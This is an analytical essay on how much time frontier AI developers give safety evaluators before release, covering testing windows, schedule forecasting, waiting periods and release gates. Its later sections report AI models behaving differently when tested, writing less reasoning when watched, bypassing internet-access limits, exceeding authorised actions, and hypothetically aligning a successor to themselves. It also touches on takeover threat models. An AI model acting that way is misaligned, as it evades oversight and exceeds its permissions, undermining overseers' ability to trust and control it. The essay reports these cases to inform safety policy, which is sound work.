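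METR published its outside review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the model's launch. By then the review could influence later decisions, but not the decision to release the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic had been right to release it but that the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Both judgements can be correct, because a company can make the right decision without enough evidence for it.

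### Whether the windows are shrinking

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that their time with models had shrunk from weeks to days, but the article doesn't give the number of testers or identify the models.

The published periods METR has had to evaluate OpenAI's models roughly tripled over a year and then fell by about a third. METR had 6 days with o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5, 15 days with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no dates, but lists what OpenAI provided, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer restrictions) and the model's raw reasoning. For GPT-4.5, METR had worked with an earlier checkpoint, so its access had improved in at least one respect.

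The UK institute had up to 7 days with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, 8 days with Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6. The 8 days began on a Thursday, so if they were consecutive calendar days, they included 6 working days, twice as many as the institute had with Opus 4.6. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, and the institute may have planned a smaller study of Opus 4.6.

The testers who spoke to Axios may still be right, since they may work for organisations that publish no dates. The same amount of time also allows less testing as models improve. METR had about two weeks each for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from about 1.5 hours for o3 to 2.7 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Longer tasks generally take longer to run and produce longer records that someone has to check.

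### Missing windows

The table includes only releases for which somebody published a figure or a partial date, and miclchen warns that these releases may not represent the industry. Its one entry for Google DeepMind is "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, an invitation to outside researchers that closed in January 2025, offered early use of the company's next frontier models without stating how long access would last.

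A table like this omits models that evaluators had no time to test before launch. For example, METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from a Chinese developer, without the company's involvement, as it occasionally does after a model's release. METR had zero days to test them before launch, but nobody would list that as a short testing window. As a result, a company that starts giving evaluators three days can look worse than one that gives them none.

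It is hard to tell whether the published figures overstate or understate the time evaluators usually get. Developers have a reason to publish long evaluation periods, which make them look responsible, while evaluators have a reason to mention short ones, which help explain weak conclusions.

Evaluators may also hesitate to complain about short windows. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributed the short windows to this dependence. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says the review was meant to check for confidential material and led to no changes that METR considered problematic. An evaluator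 with less standing and fewer clients might find it harder to object to a deadline.

### Whether short windows let hazards through

A short evaluation window can leave a developer knowing too little without leading it to a bad decision. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities, and Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6. The developers released both models with an important question unanswered, though the answer might have been reassuring.

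An uneventful release doesn't show that the testing window was long enough either. A model that can't do much damage won't cause a disaster even if nobody tests it, and the same three days could be far too few for its successor.

Better evidence would come from faults discovered after launch. For each one, a developer could record whether the version that evaluators tested already had it, and how many hours of work it took to find. If users found it within an hour, the evaluators were probably testing the wrong things, and another week of the same tests might not have helped. If a specialist needed three weeks to find it and the evaluators had only one, lack of time is a much more likely reason they missed it.

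## Warning signs while the work is under way

A reviewer has to notice that safety work is falling behind while there is still time to move the launch date, because faults found after launch can only be used to improve the next plan.

### Earned schedule

Earned schedule, a method that Walt Lipke introduced in 2003, turns the work finished so far into a forecast of the finish date. The reviewer looks up how many weeks the original plan allowed for that amount of work, and this number is the earned schedule. Lipke (2020), in *Schedule Performance Impact from Rework*, gives the formulas:

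Index = earned schedule ÷ actual time

Forecast duration = planned duration ÷ index

Suppose a team is six weeks into a ten-week plan for safety testing and has finished only the work planned for the first four weeks.

4 ÷ 6 = 0.67

10 ÷ 0.67 = 15 weeks

The team is two weeks behind and loses another third of a week every week, so it is on course to finish five weeks late.

Another of Lipke's formulas gives the pace the team would need to finish on time. It has six weeks of planned work left and four weeks to do it in:

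(10 − 4) ÷ (10 − 6) = 1.5

To catch up, the team would have to work 2.25 times as fast as it has so far. If a manager promises that it will, the reviewer can ask what will speed it up that much.

The usual alternative is to divide the number of tasks completed by the number due, as DCMA's baseline execution index does. That ratio returns to 1.0 when a project finishes, however late, because the team has then completed every task that was due. The earned schedule index of a ten-week project that took 15 weeks ends at 0.67 (10/15).

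The finish date on the team's own chart can also be too optimistic. The US Department of Energy's training slides, *PARS user advanced training session 7* (2024), list as a weakness of schedules the assumption that future performance will be 1.0, meaning that all the remaining work will go to plan. In the example, the chart would show a finish in week 12. That is the better forecast if a one-off problem, such as a broken server, caused the whole delay. If the tests are taking longer than expected, week 15 is more likely.

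*Refining earned schedule* cites a 2007 comparison by Vanhoucke and Vandevoorde in which a method based on earned schedule forecast project durations better than the other methods tested. But the method can make safety testing look further along than it is. A team that runs the easy automated tests first will look ahead of plan until it reaches the hard ones. The team can also finish many tasks that could slip without delaying the project while a task on the critical path makes no progress, so a reviewer should calculate a separate index for the critical path.

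If retraining invalidates half of the four weeks' work, the earned schedule drops to two weeks and the forecast rises to 30 weeks. That forecast is probably too long, because repeating a test usually takes less time than setting it up and running it the first time.

### Why people report progress too favourably

The formula works only if the team reports its progress honestly. If the team in the example has finished four weeks of work but reports 5.5, the index rises to 0.92 and the forecast falls to 10.9 weeks, which hides about four weeks of delay.

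Such exaggeration seems to be common. Kelly, in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, quotes a 2014 research review as finding that software project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. This implies that more than 40% of reports are too optimistic. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a very similar figure from a 2007 paper by Snow and colleagues, which is probably the same finding, not independent confirmation. It also mentions the "ninety percent" syndrome, in which people exaggerate how nearly complete their work is.

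Researchers call the reluctance to report bad news the "mum effect". It can make runaway projects worse, according to *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001). *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, by Keil, Smith and colleagues, says that senior managers often take weeks or months, and sometimes years, to become fully aware that a large project is in trouble. Researchers quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compensate For Overoptimistic Project Leaders* reviewed 14 studies of status reporting and concluded that complex IT projects "fail one day at a time", generally after numerous warning signs.

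A simple defence against overly optimistic progress reports is to give no credit for partly finished work. A test counts as zero until somebody has written up its result and a second person has checked it. This makes early progress look too slow, but it leaves little room for optimism. People can still take shortcuts that make a task look finished.

### Predicting delay from project records

Many software teams log every task, so a computer can look for signs of delay without asking anyone how the work is going. Choetkiertikul, Dam and colleagues, in *Predicting delays in software projects using networked classification*, studied 11,851 tasks from five open-source projects. Their models predicted delays from facts such as how long a task had waited, how often someone had reopened it and how many other tasks its developer had open.

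Links between tasks can also help reveal delays. In one study, about 57% of the tasks were related to at least one other. One task looked safe on its own record, but four others were blocking it, three of which were late, and it turned out to be late too.

Two measures describe how well such a model works. Precision is the share of its alarms that prove correct, and recall is the share of late tasks that it catches. For Choetkiertikul and colleagues, both ranged from 46% to 97%. Suppose that 20 of a project's 100 tasks will be late:

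- At 97% on both measures, the model raises 20 alarms, of which 19 are correct, and misses one late task.
- At 46% on both, it also raises 20 alarms, but 11 are false and it misses 11 late tasks.

*Characterization and prediction of issue-related risks in software projects*, which also covered five open-source projects, reports precision of 48% to 81% and recall of 23% to 90%. At 23% recall, the model missed more than three-quarters of the late tasks. A laboratory would therefore have to test such a model on its own records before relying on it. Even without a model, a reviewer can check whether the tasks a safety test depends on are late.

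Kula, Greuter and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects using Delay Patterns*, predicted how late larger pieces of work would be. They used records of 4,040 "epics" from 270 teams at the Dutch bank ING, where an epic usually takes three to twelve months. They divided each epic's plan into ten equal parts and updated the forecast after each part. The epics' delays followed four patterns.

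| Pattern | Share of epics | Median final delay, relative to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Late at the start, partial recovery, late finish | 36% | 23% |
| On time until the last few parts | 44% | 17% |
| Growing delay early on, then recovery | 14% | 11% |
| Repeated delays and recoveries | 6% | 9% |

The largest group is the most worrying for a reviewer because its epics looked fine until near the end. They had more incidents and unplanned work than the others, and more of their work had to pass security testing. Kula and colleagues caution that these differences don't show what caused the delays. Still, a good index six weeks into a ten-week plan gives little reassurance, especially if the hardest tests come last.

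The model's average error fell from 19% of the planned duration at the first update to 4% at the last. For a ten-week plan, that is a drop from about two weeks to less than half a week. The first error is about as large as the typical delay, so the early forecasts were not a reliable way to distinguish epics that would finish on time from those that would be late. Kula and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast in the last 30% of a plan may come too late to help the team meet the planned date, but they point out that it could still justify postponing a launch.

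The study measured the size of the prediction errors instead of counting right and wrong alarms, so it gives no false-alarm rate. It also left out unfinished epics and those whose delays were far from the average. No epic in the final data ran more than 83% over its plan, so the study didn't test the model on the extreme delays that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in IT projects.

### HealthCare.gov

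HealthCare.gov is the US government website where people in many states buy health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched it on 1 October 2013. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for CMS's parent department, interviewed 86 people and reviewed thousands of documents to find out why. It counted 18 documented warnings to CMS between July 2011 and July 2013, each with substantial detail about the project's shortcomings. Some of the signs were visible long before launch:

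- From February 2012, the main contractor, CGI Federal, wrote in weekly status reports that late decisions about requirements were affecting the timeline.
- In February 2013, an outside reviewer found a high number of coding defects.
- In July 2013, a fairly simple system for creating accounts missed its delivery date. A week later, CMS staff had found 105 defects in it.
- By August 2013, CMS staff and contractors knew they could not finish testing the site's functions before the launch.

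CMS never completed a full test of the parts working together because they arrived too late. About two months before the launch, it increased its staff on the project from 51 to 111, but some of those involved felt it was already too late for newcomers to learn the work.

The warnings didn't reach everyone who needed them. One consultant's reports went only to technical staff, and another's recommendations went only to senior officials. According to the inspector general, technical staff began to avoid passing on bad news, largely because they expected to succeed in the end and saw little benefit in causing alarm. Negative reports also became so common that people stopped reacting to them. A separate audit of 20 CMS contracts, summarised by Healthcare Dive, found that the agency did not always identify contractors' delays.

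The date stayed fixed for several reasons. Some staff wrongly believed that the law required the site to open on 1 October, when it required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January 2014. Others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CGI Federal didn't ask for more time because the White House had publicly committed to the date and the company assumed that CMS would refuse. The inspector general found no formal discussion of a delay among CMS's leaders.

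Instead, CMS postponed the Spanish-language site and a tool for browsing insurance plans, and it relaxed a security condition for launch. A week before launch, its chief information security officer objected that the main system did not reasonably meet the agency's security requirements. Three days later, the head of CMS signed a temporary authorisation letting the system run for six months, provided the agency completed the security testing.

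The 18 warnings look decisive now because the launch failed. How much weight they deserved at the time depends partly on how many projects receive similar warnings and launch without serious trouble. One CMS official recalled a sense that major projects are "always like this". The account system's failure was harder to dismiss than another critical report because it showed the team could not deliver even a simple part on time.

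### Signs in AI releases

In the table, "documented" means a published source describes the sign in an AI release. "Inferred" means the sign carries over from HealthCare.gov or other software projects. A documented sign doesn't prove that the release had too little time for safety work.

| Sign | Basis | Whether an outsider can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch date stays the same while training slips | Inferred | Rarely, because both dates are usually internal | The plan had a buffer for the delay |
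| Evaluators test an earlier checkpoint | Documented | Often, in the system card | The final version differs very little |
| The developer drops a test | Documented, but disputed | Sometimes, by comparing system cards and policies | The test no longer works, or a better one has replaced it |
| The developer waives a condition for release | Inferred | Only if someone publishes the exception | Another safeguard covers the same risk |
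| An evaluator declines to give a conclusion | Documented | Only if the evaluator or developer reports it | The evaluator's question was broader than the release decision required |
| The company fixes a launch event before it has the results | Documented | Sometimes, from invitations or press reports | A tested fallback model is ready |

If training runs late but the release date doesn't move, an insider can ask what the team cut from the plan to absorb the delay. If the team cut buffer time, the plan is working as intended. If nobody can name anything, the time has probably come out of testing.

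Giving outside evaluators an earlier checkpoint of a model is a weak warning sign, but it becomes a stronger one if nobody repeats the important tests on the final version. METR had a week with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and miclchen quotes Anthropic's statement that the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Dropping a planned safety test can be a warning sign. In one disputed case, the press reported that OpenAI had run its misuse tests on specially trained versions of older models only. The timing helps show why a team dropped a test. A team that drops a faulty test months before release, with a written reason, is probably improving its plan, while one that drops a difficult test in the last week is more likely to be trying to keep its release date.

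**Waived conditions.** An exception is less worrying if a named person has signed it and it expires. CMS's temporary authorisation had both safeguards. The agency did more security testing in December 2013 and signed a full one-year authorisation the following March. But the site was handling personal information in the meantime. An AI developer can't always undo harm that occurs before the missing work is finished.

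**An evaluator may reach no conclusion.** The clearest example is Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally. Outsiders usually learn of such a decision from the system card, after the company has released the model. Anthropic's staff could have known earlier, so this sign is much more useful to a company's staff than to outsiders.

**The company schedules a launch event before it has the safety results.** In the documented case, OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before it had them. Outsiders seldom learn when a company set its launch date, but they can sometimes work out how long it had to act on an evaluator's findings. According to dates miclchen collected, METR finished evaluating o1-preview three days before its launch in September 2024, and shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its launch in August 2025. Neither gap was long enough for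 a two-week round of retraining and retesting. OpenAI may have had reassuring results of its own, but if METR had found a serious fault, the company would have had to delay the launch or release the model with the fault.

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, provided that they have different causes. Suppose that 40% of plans are too short, and that a sign appears in 80% of those and in 40% of the rest. These figures are invented. Seeing the sign raises the chance that a plan is too short to:

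(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.57

A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the chance from 57% to 73%. But if late training forced the team both to test an early checkpoint and to drop a test, the two signs aren't independent, and the chance stays close to 57%.

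## Minimum times, conditions for release, and moved dates

A developer can protect safety work in advance by setting a minimum number of days before a model can be used or sold. It can also set conditions that it must meet first, however long that takes.

In the release plan simulated earlier, the team had a 60% chance of finishing all the required work by day 44. If the only rule were a 44-day minimum, the company could launch with work unfinished in four cases out of ten. A gate would prevent that if someone checked the work honestly, but the launch could then fall anywhere between day 34 and day 64. Executives who had already announced a date would also have a strong reason to push for approval.

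### The 20-day guideline

The best-known minimum is 20 business days, which the EU Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most external evaluations. Companies that sign the code also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.

The guideline is much weaker than a legal minimum. Signing is voluntary, although a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The word "appropriate" is also broad enough to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, according to Charnock and colleagues. A signatory that gave evaluators 12 days could argue that the evaluation was one of the exceptions.

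AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated." This wording sets a condition instead of a number of days. It suits an unusual test better than a fixed period does, but it gives evaluators a weaker basis for objecting when a developer offers them only a few days.

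Some American states have gone further in requiring outside scrutiny, but not in setting minimum times for testing. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An annual audit can't protect the time for testing each model when a company releases several a year.

At present, a minimum of 20 business days would lengthen far more evaluations than it shortened if companies followed it, because nearly all the published testing windows are shorter than that. The minimum could still become the norm. A developer that might have allowed ten weeks could allow four and say that it had followed the guideline. People tend to fill the time they have, as the students with one-week and two-week deadlines did.

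The minimum time could also be longer for larger changes to a model. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for a minor update, deeper access for a significant jump in abilities, and the deepest access for a step change in abilities or when the release decision depends on the results. Regulators could use the same three levels to set minimum times.

### Waiting periods

Evaluators can have their full 20 days while the developer's staff are already using the model to build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a legal limit on that use in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, no company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's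 *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI").

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

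Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a much longer wait. Under one option, companies could not use an AI model for research and development until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The public would then probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the usual order. The rule would have little effect if self-improvement turned out to be slow, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development very much might accept it.

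| Source | What the minimum covers | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators' time with a model | 20 business days for most evaluations | Guideline for signatories |
| Anthropic | Use in capabilities research | 14 days | Voluntary trial |
| Amodei | Use in capabilities research | 60 to 90 days | Proposal for a US law |
| AI Futures Project | Use in AI research and development | About 9 months | Proposal for US regulation |

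Ninety days would just cover the 12-week round of testing budgeted earlier, and 14 days would cover a sixth of it. But a waiting period doesn't require testing, so a developer could leave the model untouched for 90 days and still comply. It also restricts only one kind of use, so staff could give the new model access to customer data or security systems on the first day. A fixed testing period before any internal deployment would prevent that, but it would be a greater burden on the company because staff couldn't use the model for their work until the period ended.

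### Whether 14 days is too short

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of models before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that all progress halts during each wait:

6 × 14 = 84 days

That adds less than three months before the catastrophe he expects. He thinks six generations may well be too many, and the second assumption is also generous, since researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

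In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the median delay that different waiting periods would cause to two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

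The estimates are very uncertain. For the longer period, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. His group also favours slowing AI down, though that would give it little reason to make these delays look small.

Lifland still calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. That practice is a better defence of the delay than its length. To keep a new model out of capabilities research for 90 days, a company must be able to tell who is using the model and for what, and a two-week trial tests that ability with little disruption. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

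Neither reply answers Häggström's other complaint. Amodei thinks the industry should wait 60 to 90 days, but he won't make Anthropic do so alone.

A waiting period of any length can have loopholes. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software engineer's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. The company also has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and when training has ended. If the waiting period starts when training ends, researchers could use a nearly finished checkpoint for a month beforehand. A workable rule would have to cover checkpoints as well as finished models.

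### Gates based on safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm in a particular use. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a form of pacing in which a company must convince outside auditors with a safety case before it deploys a model. If the argument doesn't convince them, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

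With a gate like this, how long a model is held back can depend on what testers find. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to align its successor to itself instead of to people. The company should take that model out of use until it has a good fix, and a waiting period set in advance can't account for how long that will take. A gate also gives developers a reason to choose a safer design that costs more to run, because the safer model can go into use sooner.

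The group's example of a strict gate is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at roughly 1% a month. If the risks were independent, three companies at that limit for 18 months would together run a risk of:

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

This is close to the 40% the group uses in its illustration, down from 75% at full speed. But if the same work took 36 months at the same monthly limit, the total would reach 66%. A monthly cap therefore has to fall as the period gets longer, or it will allow more total danger than it seems to. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" in one sense, but is still unsure that companies could stay below it.

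Westover, writing for the same organisation, thinks safety cases are the wrong condition to set for now. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and would probably approve dangerous work. Apollo Research's decision that it couldn't formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat supports his argument.

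He also points out that a gate on deployment doesn't prevent people from stealing a model, or the method for making it, before deployment. Such a gate also gives developers a reason to avoid tests that might produce alarming results. A company could, for example, show auditors the checkpoints that behaved well and withhold the others.

Westover would prefer a stopgap, such as a six-month delay before companies use new models for AI research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. The delay is easier to check, but someone still has to decide what to do with the model after six months. If risk assessment hasn't improved by then, the delay will only have postponed that decision.

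### Gates based on capability

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond certain levels of capability until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, on which a lower score is better.

OpenAI published some of its measurements with the proposal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists them as logarithms. The middle column converts them to ordinary perplexity, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

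| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, of an unknown kind |

The steps are small, but Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at each one. He expects more abilities to appear at the next step and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

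If a perplexity forecast made before a training run showed that the model was likely to cross a limit, this gate would help planners by giving safety staff the length of the run to prepare, plus any time after it.

The condition for opening the gate is much harder to schedule. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and nobody has invented one yet. He doesn't specify the milestone itself, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until someone settles these points, a developer couldn't schedule anything that comes after the gate, and rivals could disagree about whether it had opened.

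Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of danger. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the weaknesses Pachocki himself lists: companies test on different data, the score doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so Google or Anthropic couldn't compare their models with them until the companies agreed on shared test data. A developer could also stay just inside the limit and use longer reasoning to match the abilities of a model beyond it. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity, and this gap is a good reason to insist on them.

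Companies already set their own conditions for release, but they can also loosen them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes a similar exception in OpenAI's policy, which since 2025 has allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. A reviewer can't treat either policy as a fixed condition, since a rival's actions may change it.

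### Who should be able to block a model

Amodei wants the government to have the power to block commercial releases, frontier training and internal deployment when the risk to the public is unacceptable. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, but according to Diario TI, he gives no values for them.

The AI Futures Project warns that safety cases are especially open to abuse by officials, because judging them is subjective and a hostile government could reject the cases of a company it disliked. A rule that limits every company's computing power equally doesn't give officials this opportunity. Neither does a fixed waiting period, unless an agency can lengthen it for one company at a time. A law could reduce that risk by requiring any extension to apply to the whole industry.

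Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

The blogger Zvi has the opposite worry, that mandatory tests and audits will have no force. He argues that major laboratories already test their models, and that a company that only wanted to comply could write a risk report that reveals little. If he is right, an agency may need the power to block a model just to make developers take its questions seriously.

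### Starting before the model is finished

A minimum testing period is less burdensome if evaluators can do part of the work before it begins. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who have roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting them permanently. He wants them to examine training methods as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment.

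Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators work continuously, under terms agreed in advance. An evaluator already inside the company can learn its tools, inspect its monitoring and test the restrictions on its AI agents while the next model is still training. When the final version is ready, nobody has to spend the first week negotiating access. The evaluator can also ask to see checkpoints that the developer would rather not hand over.

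Early trials were much smaller. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

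It is unclear how much better the permanent arrangements will be. Zvi thinks the companies have not delivered full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators may see sensitive information by accident, and suggest vetting staff and restricting what they can take away. They also want the developer to give a reason whenever it refuses a request. A record of refusals would make it easier to tell whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or avoiding an inconvenient question.

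The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports may be too slow to inform a decision about a particular model, since a 60-day wait could begin and end between two of them. The evaluators therefore need a faster way to report concerns, and the paper proposes taking serious unresolved ones to the company's board or another oversight body.

### The dates that moved in 2026

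In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after finding that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the company used the time to tighten its security and run more safety tests. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. The pause gave the testers more time, but it didn't require OpenAI to wait for a conclusion about safety before releasing the model.

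OpenAI stopped again in September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed limits on its internet access, and that the company was pausing training and tool use for its most capable models. This time it set a condition instead of a length, saying it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Of the year's delays, this is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release.

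Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic is using the time to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

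This delay combines a minimum time with a condition, since Anthropic will wait six weeks and then go ahead only if it is satisfied. The condition is the weak part, because the company hasn't published a test for deciding whether it is satisfied.

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The security team, however, gets the full six weeks of extra time to prepare before there is a new AI model to steal.

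Outsiders can't easily check any of this because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The one piece of supporting evidence is that Anthropic told investors in an October filing, before its shares went on sale, that it had delayed pretraining by "more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the next delay directly if the company recorded the planned date, the reason and the conditions for restarting when it first made the plan.

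### Rivals that do not wait

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A company that waits alone may lose the lead to one that takes less care.

In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In November, it took far smaller steps without waiting for anyone else. Amodei proposes to handle the rest through a law that binds every frontier company in the United States.

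Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project replies that they would slow down too, because they learn from American models and would have less advanced ones to copy or steal. Westover adds that the United States is several months ahead. That lead could easily cover a 60-day wait, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement.

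Others argue that a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. The writer Scott Alexander disagrees. According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one the world will need safety-minded people inside the companies that are still racing. Zvi rejects this and says that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. The disagreement depends largely on whether a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals safer or just faster, and nobody has good evidence on that.

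The commercial cost of waiting is also uncertain. Anthropic continued to release products during the autumn, including two new models on 9 November, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that the company was joining major share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy its shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors don't mind a slower schedule.
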